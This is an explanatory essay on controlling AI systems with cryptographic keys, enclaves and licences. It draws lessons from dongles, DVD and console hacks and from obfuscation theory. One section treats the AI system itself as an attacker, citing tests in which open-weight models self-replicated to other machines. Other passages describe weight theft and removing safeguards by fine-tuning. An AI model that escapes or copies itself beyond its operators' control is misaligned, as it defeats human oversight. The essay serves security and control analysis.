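# Controlling AI systems with software keys and ownership tokens, and how such locks fail

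## What a key lock on an AI system is, and whom it has to stop

A key lock on an AI system lets the system run, or make working copies of itself, only when the holder of a secret cryptographic key agrees. Software companies have sold programs with similar locks since about 1980. Several groups now propose such locks for AI, some because they fear theft of valuable models and others because they fear AI systems that spread beyond anyone's control. Whether a lock could hold depends on what the key guards and who is trying to get past it.

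### Weights, keys and enclaves

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The rest is the architecture, the plan for combining those numbers. Anyone who has both in readable form can run and copy the model.

Model weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), a study from an American research organisation that drew on interviews with 32 experts, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret which many engineers have to know,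 and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. An encrypted file can be copied as easily as any other, but the copy is useless without the key. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can check this. It does not hide the message. A key holder could sign a licence, which is a message such as "this device may run this model until Friday", and the device could verify that the licence is genuine.

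An ordinary processor cannot compute with encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt them first. It can do this inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner and from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Enclaves usually come with attestation, a statement signed by the chip identifying itself and the software it is running. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the combination as a way to protect weights while they are in use. The key custodian (whoever holds the key and decides when to use it) releases the key to the enclave only after checking the attestation.

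### What the key guards

The simplest use of a key is to encrypt the model's weights. A key can also guard the hardware, as in proposals for chips that run only with a current licence. The forum post *what if we enforced ai model safety at the level of gpus* argues for this approach on the grounds that graphics processors are scarce and every advanced model needs them. The weights could then be public, since the lock would be on the machines that can run them. Or the key may control only a record of who owns the system, such as an ownership token (a blockchain entry that its current holder can transfer by signing).

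These are easy to confuse. A person can hold undisputed title to a model while strangers run stolen copies of it. Watermarks, hidden marks by which an owner can recognise a copy, don't prevent this. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which proposes building a key into a model's weights, notes that a watermark helps to prove ownership after a leak but leaves the model fully usable. The paper presents its key as a complement to an enclave, which protects the running machine, while the key limits how useful a leaked file is to whoever finds it.

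None of these locks can protect the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this know-how is spread over source code, documents and people's heads, unlike the model's weights, which sit in a single file. Some of it can leak in a short conversation. Locking one copy of a model is also useless after its developer has published the weights.

### A password prompt and an encrypted file

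In a program with an access check, the file contains everything the program needs, but its first instruction might compare what the user types with a stored password and stop the program if they don't match. A key-dependent program can't run without the key. For example, the owner might encrypt the whole program with a key derived from the password and hand out only the encrypted file. That file contains no instruction to stop, but without the key it is a string of meaningless bytes.

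Someone can use the program with the password prompt without knowing the password by deleting the comparison, because everything behind it is already present. *VirtSC* (2019), a paper on protecting software against tampering, explains that a user can make a program skip its licence check by altering particular bytes in the program file, and can also change the program in memory while it runs. Developers respond by adding code that checks whether other code has changed. This makes the attack harder, but the attacker can alter the added code too, because it also runs on their machine.

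Deleting an instruction from the encrypted file achieves nothing, since what the attacker lacks is the content. The remaining option is to guess the key. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them per second would need some ten billion billion years to try them all. (A password that a person made up is far easier to guess, and encryption with a key derived from it is no stronger than the password.)

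Better cryptography does not rescue an access check. The installer of Windows 95 accepted any serial number that passed a few simple tests on its digits, so people who learned the rule could invent valid numbers. A digital signature would have stopped them from inventing numbers and would have left the check just as easy to delete. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, a proposal for models that anyone may download but that work properly only with the owner's permission, write out this naive design for an AI model:

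locked model(x, p) = M(x) if Verify(h(x), p) is true, and no output otherwise.

Here M is the original model, x is the user's input and p is the owner's signed permission. h(x) is a code computed from the input, which ties the permission to one request so that the user cannot reuse it for another. Even if the signature cannot be forged, anyone who holds the file can find the branch that checks it, remove that branch and keep M. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check built so deeply into the computation that removing it would wreck the model's abilities. That would turn an access check into something closer to a key-dependent program, which is much harder to build.

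A key-dependent program is still vulnerable when someone uses it. After decryption, the readable program sits in memory, where it is no better protected than the program with the password prompt. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of AI models inside phone apps, got the AI functions running in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them, using an attack it calls unsophisticated. The result affected 347 apps, because other apps used the same models and the same protection. Many apps left the decrypted model in memory for longer than they needed it.

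Phone apps of 2020 were easy to attack, but servers have the same weakness. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker has already broken into a model server and can read the unencrypted weights there. The remaining obstacle is the enormous amount of data the attacker must move out of the building. Only fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, avoids exposing the weights in memory. The strength of any other lock depends on who can get access to that memory.

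### Four adversaries

The least capable attacker is a thief with a copied file, who has unlimited time to study it but no access to the machine that runs the model. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for encrypted models, addresses this case, in which the adversary can inspect, copy and try to reverse-engineer the file but does not have the decryption keys. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that if the file were readable, a competitor could reuse it, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. Good encryption stops this thief if the key is stored elsewhere. *CryptoTensors* assumes a trustworthy key server and leaves the server's protection out of scope. A few bytes of key are easier to guard than terabytes of model, but the key still has to be guarded.

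A paying customer who owns the machine is in a much stronger position, because they have the encrypted file, a legitimate right to run it, and full control of the computer that decrypts it. Specialists in software protection call an attacker in this position the "man-at-the-end" attacker. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) lists the usual tools (simulators, debuggers, decompilers) and aims, including bypassing licence checks and running more copies than the licence allows. For AI models on customers' own devices, *LoREnc* (2026) treats inspection of physical memory and analysis of the stored weights as readily available.

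The remedy is to put a small part of the customer's machine beyond the customer's reach. The dongle, a plug-in device, was an early attempt. Dr. Dobb's advised programmers to run hard-to-reconstruct parts of their software on it. Enclaves, which are protected parts of the processor, follow the same logic. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design in which an adversary can easily obtain the encrypted model, but the decryption key comes from a secret that only code inside the enclave can read. The design must also stop the customer from changing bits of the encrypted file and learning about the weights from how the answers change. Authenticated encryption prevents this by detecting any such alteration. The customer can still keep the answers, however, and Gekker and colleagues warn that even perfectly guarded weights don't prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new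 model on the old one's answers.

A state with a laboratory can do all of this and can also take the chip apart. RAND sorts attackers into five levels by capacity, with well-resourced state operations at the top. It lists 38 ways to get a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to defeating secure hardware, armed break-ins and military takeover. Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for at least one of the upper two.

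These ratings are expert judgements, and the experts agreed far less about states than about lesser attackers. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a chip's power use or radio emissions, were among the most disputed. According to the study, its ratings may well be too low, because most state operations never become public. Gekker and colleagues add that designers did not build today's enclaves to withstand sustained attack by states, and they cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance that might. These findings call for some caution, because the two reports share authors and several of the later report's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, an interest they disclose. Still, a commercial chip is unlikely to be safe from a government that could buy a thousand of them to practise on.

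The AI system itself is an unusual case because it is both what the lock protects and a possible attacker. It can act only after somebody has unlocked it, and it then has whatever tools, network connections and passwords its operators have given it. Gekker and colleagues describe AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as combining an insider's access with an outsider's ability to operate at scale. But agents need a human to plug in a device or read a password out of a notebook. In tests on deliberately vulnerable machines, Air, Volkov and colleagues (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026) found that models with openly available weights could copy themselves to other computers, whereas models reached only through a company's online interface could not transfer their own weights. How well a lock stops the system therefore depends largely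 on whether the system can read the file containing its weights and whether it can reach the key.

### Permission to run and control of conduct

A key lock controls whether a system runs, but not what it does while running. A company with a valid licence might run an approved model on an approved chip, inside an enclave, with valid attestation. If the model then deletes a customer's records, every check has still passed. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it behaves well.

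Controlling how an AI agent behaves requires measures around the running system. Gekker and colleagues call for permission frameworks that specify which systems and data an agent may access and which of its actions need a person's approval. They would give each agent a short-lived identity with rights for one task only, instead of all the rights of the employee who started it. These frameworks may also use keys, in the form of cryptographic permission tokens, but a key that lets an agent open a database is different from the key that decrypts the agent's weights.

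The two kinds of control support each other. Many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, and Gekker and colleagues report that fine-tuning (further training) on relatively few examples can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact. Keeping the weights locked therefore prevents thieves from removing the safeguards. A custodian can also decline to renew a licence after a system has misbehaved, but the system may keep running until its current licence expires, which could take most of a month if licences last a month.

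The scheme of Cheng and colleagues goes further because it requires the owner's permission for each request. An owner who could read the requests could refuse the dangerous ones, and so begin to control what the model does as well as whether it runs. But the code h(x) that the user sends to the owner may be a cryptographic commitment, which normally hides its content, so the owner would approve requests without seeing them. If the user sends the full text instead, the owner can judge it, but the user gives up the privacy that Cheng and colleagues offer as a main reason for running the model locally.

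## Dongles, disc encryption and game consoles, 1979 to today

As soon as small computers went on sale to the public, software companies had to deal with customers who controlled the machine and could copy a floppy disk in a minute or two. The first remedy to catch on was the dongle, a device that plugged into a port on the back of the computer. Customers could still copy the disk, but the program would run only on a computer with the dongle plugged in.

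### Three generations of dongle

The simplest dongles held a serial number, which the program read at startup and compared with the expected value. An attacker could delete the comparison, as with any access check, or leave the program unchanged and imitate the dongle. Because the number never changed, someone who had recorded it once could write a small piece of software that returned it whenever the program tried to read the dongle.

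Challenge and response was meant to stop attackers from imitating a dongle. The program sends the dongle a random number c, and the dongle returns r = f(k, c), where k is a secret key inside the dongle and f is a function whose results nobody can predict without k. Recording an old answer doesn't help an attacker, because c changes each time. However, the program has to check r. If it computes f(k, c) itself, it must contain k, and a patient attacker can find it. The developer could instead store a thousand challenges with their answers, but then an imitation dongle needs only those thousand answers. Digital signatures solve this problem because the program can check answers with a public key that cannot produce them. But the attacker can still delete the check from the program. Developers responded by scattering checks through the program and delaying some of them, so that a cracked copy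 might seem to work and then fail weeks later.

The next design moved an essential routine out of the program and onto a processor inside the dongle. The computer sends inputs to the dongle and gets results back. An attacker who deletes the call to the dongle is left with a program that lacks the routine, so this is a key-dependent program on a small scale. How well it works depends on how hard the routine is to infer from its inputs and results. From two or three examples, an attacker can work out a routine that converts inches to millimetres.

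The patent *Software protection device* lists the drawbacks of running the whole program in the protected device: the method depends on the operating system, the entire product has to pass through the secure processor, and the customer's own computer does very little of the work. Dongle processors were also slow, so every call to one made the paying customer wait. Buyers of expensive specialist software, such as engineering design programs, put up with dongles, but most other customers did not.

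Mass-market software relied on product keys, strings of characters printed on the box, which cost little to issue and are easy to share. With Windows XP in 2001, Microsoft tied each retail key to one machine through online activation. The installer sent Microsoft a code derived from the computer's components, and Microsoft could refuse a key that turned up on too many computers. Large companies got volume keys that needed no activation. One leaked before Windows XP went on sale, and many pirated copies used it. Microsoft's first service pack, in 2002, would not install on machines with the leaked key, but those machines otherwise kept working.

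### Encrypted programs and sealed processors

In September 1979, the American inventor Robert Best received his first US patent on the idea of having a computer's main processor decrypt programs. The European version, *Microprocessor for Executing Enciphered Programs* (1983), describes a chip that deciphers a program piece by piece as it runs, so that even people with access to the computer's wiring never see the readable program. Best's later patent *Crypto microprocessor for executing enciphered programs* explains the weakness of earlier schemes, in which a separate device deciphered the program and the main processor then ran it from ordinary memory. A person could read the program there by probing the memory's wires, though other programs could not. In Best's design, as in today's enclaves, the memory holds only encrypted text and the readable instructions exist only inside one chip.

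The next problem was how to distribute the keys. If every processor uses the same key, a pirate doesn't need to decrypt anything, because a copy of the encrypted program will run on all of them, as the patent *Secure microprocessor* points out. If every processor has its own key, the seller has to encrypt each copy separately. Best (1984), in *Cryptographic decoder for computer programs*, found a way around this. The seller distributes the same encrypted program to everyone and gives each paying customer a "permit code", an encrypted key that works with one program and one decoder chip. In effect, the disk holds

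E_K(program),

which is the program encrypted with key K and is the same for all customers, while customer i receives

E_Di(K),

which is K encrypted with the secret Di of that customer's own chip.

This method is efficient, and the designers of DVD encryption and its successor later used versions of it. Each permit code works in only one chip, but K is the same for everyone, so anyone who extracts it from a single chip can unlock every copy of the program.

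Stephen Kent's MIT doctoral thesis, *Protecting Externally Supplied Software in Small Computers* (1980), addressed the general problem of protecting a software supplier from the person in charge of the computer, when the supplier is neither its user nor its owner. Earlier computer security had mostly protected the users of a shared machine from each other and assumed that they all trusted its operator. Kent proposed combining encryption with tamper-resistant modules, which are sealed packages containing the processor and its keys. An observer outside the package can still see the processor's pattern of memory access, a leak that later led to research on oblivious RAM.

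### The cost of opening a chip

By the 1990s, banks, telephone companies and broadcasters relied on sealed chips to protect secrets. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) collected attacks on these chips and tried to establish what each one cost. They considered it critical whether an attacker had unsupervised access to the device. A bank keeps its security module in a supervised computer room, so fairly simple protection is enough. A television subscriber has the card at home and can buy several more to practise on.

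Some attacks needed hardly any equipment. Early pay-TV cards came with all channels enabled, and the broadcaster sent a signal to turn off those the subscriber hadn't paid for. Subscribers put tape over one of the card's contacts, which kept the card from recording the change, and then cancelled their subscriptions. This weakness affects any lock that stays open until a message closes it, because the customer can block the message. A licence that expires unless the seller renews it does not have this problem.

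Other attacks targeted the chip itself. Anderson and Kuhn used $30 worth of pharmacy supplies to expose a smartcard's working chip. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip, cost several million dollars, but attackers with little money could rent time on one. A Cambridge laboratory reconstructed the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks. Anderson and Kuhn also described glitching, in which the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power or clock so that it carries out a wrong instruction. If this happens when the chip is about to reject a password, the chip may accept it instead.

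The best-known case in the paper is the DS5002FP, a processor from Dallas Semiconductor that worked much as Best had proposed. Card payment terminals and pay-TV systems used it, and a European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure processors on general sale. The chip had a protective metal layer (in one version), a self-destruct pin and decoy memory accesses to confuse anyone monitoring its wires. Markus Kuhn got past these defenses without opening the chip or breaking its cipher. The processor encrypted its data one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so he could feed it more than 300 guesses a second, observe how it responded, and eventually extract the entire contents of its memory.

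Kuhn used an ordinary PC, a circuit that cost less than $100 to build and a test clip that cost about $200. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory, and he published the full account in 1998. The flaw was specific to that chip, and encrypting larger blocks of data would have made this search impractical. Still, the case shows that an expert endorsement was weak evidence of security when nobody had paid skilled people to attack the product. Anderson and Kuhn complain that banks in particular avoided hostile testing.

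Anderson and Kuhn found that only nuclear weapons designers expected a well-funded attacker with the device in hand. American designers buried the code lock deep inside the weapon and added mechanisms that would wreck the weapon if a thief tampered with it. Soldiers also guarded it. Even so, a senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and "at most one can impose cost and delay". Anderson and Kuhn advised engineers to assume that attackers will open some devices, and to build the system so that this isn't a disaster. In particular, they warned against universal secrets, which are keys that are the same in every device.

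### DVDs and shared keys

DVD encryption, the Content Scramble System, appeared in 1996 and relied on secret keys. Each licensed manufacturer received a player key. Each disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of its disc key, one for each player key, so any licensed player could decrypt one copy and play the film. If a player key leaked, the licensing body could leave the matching copy off future discs, but this would also have stopped every legitimate player that used the key from playing those discs.

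In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. It used a player key that Xing Technology had hidden badly in its software player. All discs on sale had to work with Xing's player, so this one key could decrypt them all. DVD encryption keys were also only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, and within weeks the programmer Frank Stevenson showed that flaws in the cipher cut the search for a disc key to tens of millions of guesses. An ordinary PC could do that in less than a minute without any player key, so revoking Xing's key would not have stopped this attack. The licensing body couldn't change the cipher without making millions of players obsolete.

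### AACS and revocable keys

The designers of AACS, the encryption system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, used a strong cipher and planned for leaks. Their method comes from broadcast encryption, a branch of cryptography. In a simple version, the keys are arranged in a tree that splits in two at every level, with a key at each branching point and endpoint, and one player at each endpoint. Each player holds only the keys on its own path to the root, which is 21 keys if there are about a million players (2^20). A disc normally carries one copy of its key, encrypted with the root key that every player has. To shut out one player, the licensing body instead encrypts the disc's key 20 times, with the keys of the 20 branches that lead off that player's path. Every player except the revoked one holds one of those 20 keys. AACS uses a refinement called subset difference, which can exclude r players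 with at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies, however many players there are.

The encryption worked, but the software players again exposed their keys. In December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64 published a program that could copy HD DVDs once it had a disc's key, which could be found in a PC's memory while a player was running. Two months later another hobbyist found a key that could decrypt every disc issued until then. The licensing body revoked the exposed players' keys and the manufacturers sent out updates. Discs with new keys went on sale in May 2007, about a week after the replacement key had leaked.

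Revocation kept other owners' players working and forced attackers to start again with later discs, but it could not protect discs already sold. It also depends on knowing which key has leaked. An attacker who keeps a player's key private and publishes only the keys of individual films gives the licensing body much less evidence of which player to revoke. Individual keys limit the damage most where each key protects something different, as with a bank card that opens one account. They help less with films, because every buyer gets the same film and a single decrypted copy can be shared with anyone online.

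### A signing mistake on the PlayStation 3

Game consoles rely on a different secret, the manufacturer's signing key. A console runs only programs signed with that key, but it stores only the public key, so customers cannot extract the signing key from it. Anderson and Kuhn recommended public-key methods partly for this reason. Every console still depends on one secret, but the manufacturer can keep it in its own vault.

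Sony gave its signing key away by accident. The PlayStation 3 used a standard type of signature in which the signer picks a fresh random number k for each message and computes

s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n).

Here z is a code computed from the message, d is the secret key, r is a number derived from k, and n is a public constant. Anyone can see r and s and work out z. A single signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d, which is not enough to find either. If the signer uses the same k twice, the two signatures give two equations with the same two unknowns, and anyone can solve them for d with school algebra. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced at a conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same k every time.

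George Hotz, an American hacker, published one of the console's most important keys a few days later. Owners could now run any program they liked by giving it a signature that the console could not distinguish from Sony's. The cipher was sound and nobody had opened a chip, but one programming error had exposed a single signing key and undone the lock on tens of millions of machines. Sony sued Hotz and settled in 2011. Later system software closed the hole on consoles whose owners installed it.

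### The Xbox One

Hackers also broke the security of Microsoft's first two consoles. Every original Xbox, released in 2001, had the same secret key, and Andrew Huang, a student at MIT, read it off the wires between two chips. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project criticises Microsoft for using one security system to keep out copied games, Linux and amateur software, which gave three groups of people a reason to break it. Before the Xbox 360 launched, a Microsoft engineer promised levels of security that hackers had never seen, as reported in CDRinfo's *Microsoft Says Xbox 360 is "hack-proof"* (2005), but people were playing copied games on it within a year.

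In his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen, one of the engineers behind the Xbox One, acknowledged that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. He said that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone nearly six years without this happening. He was right about the Xbox One but wrong about the PlayStation 4, on which owners with older system software had been running copied games since early 2018.

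3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an audience member's account of the talk, describes the design. Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker and assumed the owner could tamper with every wire and part except the inside of the main chip, where the features were too small to alter at a reasonable price. The console therefore trusted nothing it read from its disks or memory. A separate security processor checked each stage of start-up, and each key was available only during the stage that needed it. The main chip decrypted a game and re-encrypted it with a different key before putting it in memory. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible.

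The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013. More than twelve years later, in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of its hardware at the RE//verse conference. According to the talk's abstract, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft had protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys over time, so that breaking one version didn't open the next. The only exception was the boot ROM, a small program that starts all the others and is permanently fixed in the chip. Gaasedelen attacked it by glitching, the method Anderson and Kuhn had described thirty years earlier. Finding the right moments to glitch takes between 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

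Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because the boot ROM is part of the chip. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) adds that the attack works only on the original 2013 model and is too difficult for widespread use. Microsoft had replaced the Xbox One with a newer console years earlier.

### Four kinds of failure

Attackers defeated these locks in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

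Attackers broke most dongle-protected programs by removing the check for the dongle. Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One in a similar way, by making the chip skip the instructions guarding it rather than by forging Microsoft's signature. Putting an access check in hardware makes it harder to remove, but it can still be removed.

Huang, Johansen and Kuhn each extracted a secret from a device. Sony's signing key was calculated mathematically, without opening a device. Sellers can hide secrets better and give each device its own key, which reduces what an attacker gains from breaking one. Revoking a key after it leaks protects only what the seller has not yet released.

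A third group of attackers imitated the key, or whatever else the lock accepted as proof. Some used software that emulated a dongle. The first widespread attack on the Xbox 360, in 2006, used the same approach. The console relied on its disc drive to check whether a disc was genuine, and people changed the drive's software so that it reported every disc as genuine. The drive was outside the part of the console that Microsoft had properly protected. Challenge and response defeats simple imitation if the customer cannot tamper with the device that responds. This experience probably explains why the designers of the Xbox One trusted only the main chip.

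Finally, people could wait for the lock to open and copy the unlocked content. A film has to appear on a screen, where a camera can record it. Sellers can mark each copy to trace the source of a recording, but they can't prevent the recording itself. Programs are less exposed, because a customer can use one without seeing its instructions. An AI model is in between, since its weights can stay hidden but its answers can be used to train another model, which is called distillation.

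### Does a lock only have to be expensive to break?

Chen's target of $600 is a clear statement of the usual defence of imperfect locks. On this view a lock has done its job if breaking it costs more than the goods are worth, even if everyone knows that it can be broken. This is reasonable, but it combines two costs that need to be kept apart. Suppose that finding a break costs F, that applying it to each further machine costs c, and that each of N users gains v from it. The break is worthwhile for the users as a group if

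N × (v − c) > F.

If a million people would each save $600 and the break spreads at no cost, finding it is worthwhile as long as F, the cost of discovery, is below $600 million. No console lock would cost that much to break. If using the break costs each person $700, nobody gains, even if finding it was free. Microsoft's $600 is therefore a sensible target for c, the cost per console. A universal secret is so damaging because anyone can copy it once it is published, which brings c close to zero. An attack that requires delicate work on each circuit board stays expensive.

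The earlier consoles mostly fail this test. A modification chip for the first Xbox cost about as much as one or two games, and changing the software in an Xbox 360's disc drive was cheap. After the PlayStation 3's keys became public, owners of consoles with older system software could run copied games for free. The Xbox One passes because its protection held until after Microsoft had stopped selling the console, and the eventual break is hard to repeat on a second machine.

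It is less clear how much of this was due to the engineering, because a low v may have protected the Xbox One as much as a high c. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post that gets some details wrong, plausibly argues that few people had much reason to try. Nearly all of the console's games were also available on PCs. Microsoft also offered an official developer mode in which owners could run their own programs, and Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) notes that many people used it for the kind of software that would otherwise have required hacking the console. This fits Steil's complaint about the first Xbox. It also fits the history of the PlayStation 3, which could run Linux until Sony withdrew the feature in April 2010. Members of fail0verflow said they started work on the PlayStation 3 because of that withdrawal.

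The formula also assumes that attackers care about money, but many in this history did not. Leong (2026), in *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*, reports on someone who spent four years defeating the PlayStation 2's security chip. There was no commercial reason to do this, because pirates had found ways around the chip while the console was still new. A seller who estimates F from skilled engineers' wages will overestimate it when attackers work for free.

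F may also be falling. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, describes a reported break of Nintendo's current console with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The report dates from October 2026, about sixteen months after the console went on sale. Mirchandani stresses that the method has limits and that owners can't do it with one click. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, sees a wider trend of people with modest skill using AI tools to get around console locks. These are early press reports, and they don't show how much work the tools saved. But if AI does much of the analysis, a design that would have taken a specialist years to break may now be broken sooner, and the maker cannot change the chips it has already sold.

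The calculation is much less favourable to the defender when the lock protects model weights. A console maker loses sales one at a time, can tolerate some piracy, and benefits if each machine is expensive to open. Someone who wants a model needs to open only one machine, so the cost per machine, c, hardly matters and the defence depends on F, the fixed cost of the first break. RAND's figures put training costs at $78 million or more, so a thief could spend millions of dollars on the attempt and still profit. If the lock is meant to keep a dangerous system under control, even twelve years of protection may not be enough, because the weights would still work after the lock was broken.

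## What cryptography proves about programs that cannot be copied, 1987 to today

The makers of dongles and consoles learned how strong their locks were by selling them and seeing whether anyone broke them. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have tried to prove in advance what someone who holds a program can and cannot learn from it. Their best-known result is negative, but it is narrower than people often assume.

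### Oblivious RAM

With a sealed processor like Best's or Kent's, the computer's owner can still watch which memory addresses the processor accesses, and these can reveal a lot. For example, if the program looks up a name in a sorted list by going to the middle, then to the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on, the addresses show where the name is in the list.

The processor could hide which item it needs by reading the entire memory each time. With a million items, each access would take about a million times as long. Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, which combines work they had published separately in 1987 and 1990, found much faster methods. They call a machine oblivious if the sequence of memory addresses it accesses looks the same for any two inputs that take equally long to process.

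In Goldreich's early method, the processor stores n encrypted items and some dummy items in a secret, shuffled order, and sets aside a small area with room for √n items. To fetch an item, it reads through the whole small area. If the item isn't there, the processor reads it from its place in the shuffled memory, and if it is, the processor reads an unused dummy instead. Either way, it writes the item to the small area, and after √n fetches it shuffles everything again. For every fetch, an observer sees a complete pass through the small area, then a visit to one random-looking location that hasn't been read since the last shuffle.

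For a million items the small area holds a thousand, so every fetch is still slow. Goldreich and Ostrovsky used a series of areas of increasing size to reduce the slowdown to a power of the logarithm of the memory size. They also proved that the slowdown must grow at least as fast as the logarithm. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20 and that of a trillion is about 40, so a larger memory adds little to this minimum. *Oblivious RAMs without Cryptographic Assumptions* notes that the observer still learns the total running time.

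In principle, then, a small sealed processor is enough to protect a program of any size, and everything else can sit in memory the customer controls. Most neural networks need less of this protection than other programs, because they read nearly all their weights in the same order whatever the input. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they use only some of their weights for each token, and an observer could see which ones.

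### Why no general obfuscator can exist

Oblivious RAM still depends on a chip that nobody can open. Obfuscation would remove that need by rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010; first presented in 2001) studied the ideal version, which they call a virtual black box. Someone who has the obfuscated code should learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by sending inputs to the program on a remote machine and reading the outputs.

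More precisely, for every efficient attacker A there has to be an efficient simulator S such that the difference

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]|

is negligible. Here O(P) is the obfuscated program, which A can take apart, while S can only send queries to the original program P. The attacker is after a single yes-or-no answer about P, so the definition asks very little of the obfuscator. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet it for all programs.

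Their proof uses two secret random strings, α and β, each k bits long. Program C returns β if someone enters α, and zeros otherwise:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise.

Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α and checks whether the result is β:

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send queries will almost certainly see only zeros. To get a nonzero answer from C, they would have to guess α, and to get one from D, they would have to submit a program that happens to turn α into β. With 128-bit strings, this is as hard as guessing an encryption key, so they can't tell whether C is the program above or a dummy that returns zeros for every input.

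Anyone who has the code of both programs can tell whether C is genuine by giving it to D as input. The result is 1 if C is genuine and 0 if it is the dummy, except in the very unlikely case that β is all zeros. Obfuscation doesn't prevent this, because an obfuscated C still turns α into β and an obfuscated D still detects that it does. The attacker doesn't have to understand either program, but they do need C's code, which they don't have if C runs on a remote machine and they can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

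The definition concerns one program, but the attacker here holds two, so Barak and colleagues combine them into a single program with a switch, where F(0, x) runs C and F(1, x) runs D. The attacker separates the two halves and gives C to D as input. Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated C may be too long for D, so the circuit version needs an extra step. D supplies an encrypted α and lets the attacker run C on it one logic operation at a time. If the result decrypts to β, D reveals α.

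Hiding even one bit is therefore impossible for some programs. For the programs that Barak and colleagues construct, anyone with any working version can quickly recover the entire original source code, although queries alone reveal practically nothing. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or is allowed occasional mistakes. Some encryption and signature schemes are secure in normal use, but anyone who holds a program that uses the key can recover it. Under widely believed assumptions, the result extends to threshold circuits of constant depth, which are closely related to simple neural networks.

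These results don't rule out hiding a particular useful program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and cryptographers know how to hide some simple programs, such as one that only checks a password. Nobody has shown whether a language model can be hidden. The proof also doesn't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

A weaker kind, also proposed by Barak and colleagues, is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same answer to every input, nobody can tell from an obfuscated version which one it came from. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple but impractically slow way to do this. The obfuscator searches all circuits of the original's size and outputs the alphabetically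 first one that computes the same function. Equivalent programs of the same size therefore have identical obfuscated versions.

iO can help even a seller who has only one version of a program. Suppose a protected version exists that hides some secret well. The seller can pad the ordinary version to the same size and obfuscate it, and the result will look just like an obfuscation of the protected version. It must therefore hide the secret too. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that iO is in this sense the best possible obfuscation, a result that *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites in its review of the field.

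Here is what iO could do for a program that needs a key:

P(x, p) = M(x) if G(p) = y, and no output otherwise.

M is the program to protect, p is the key that the user enters, and G is a function that stretches a random k-bit key into a random-looking string of 2k bits. The seller chooses a key, stores only y = G(key) in P, and hands out an obfuscated P, which produces output only if G(p) = y. An attacker without the key can't distinguish y from a truly random string. If y were truly random, it would almost certainly match no key, because there are 2^(2k) such strings but only 2^k keys. P would then never produce any output, just like an empty program of the same size, and under iO nobody can tell the obfuscated versions of the two apart. The attacker therefore learns no more about M from the obfuscated P than from the obfuscated empty program.

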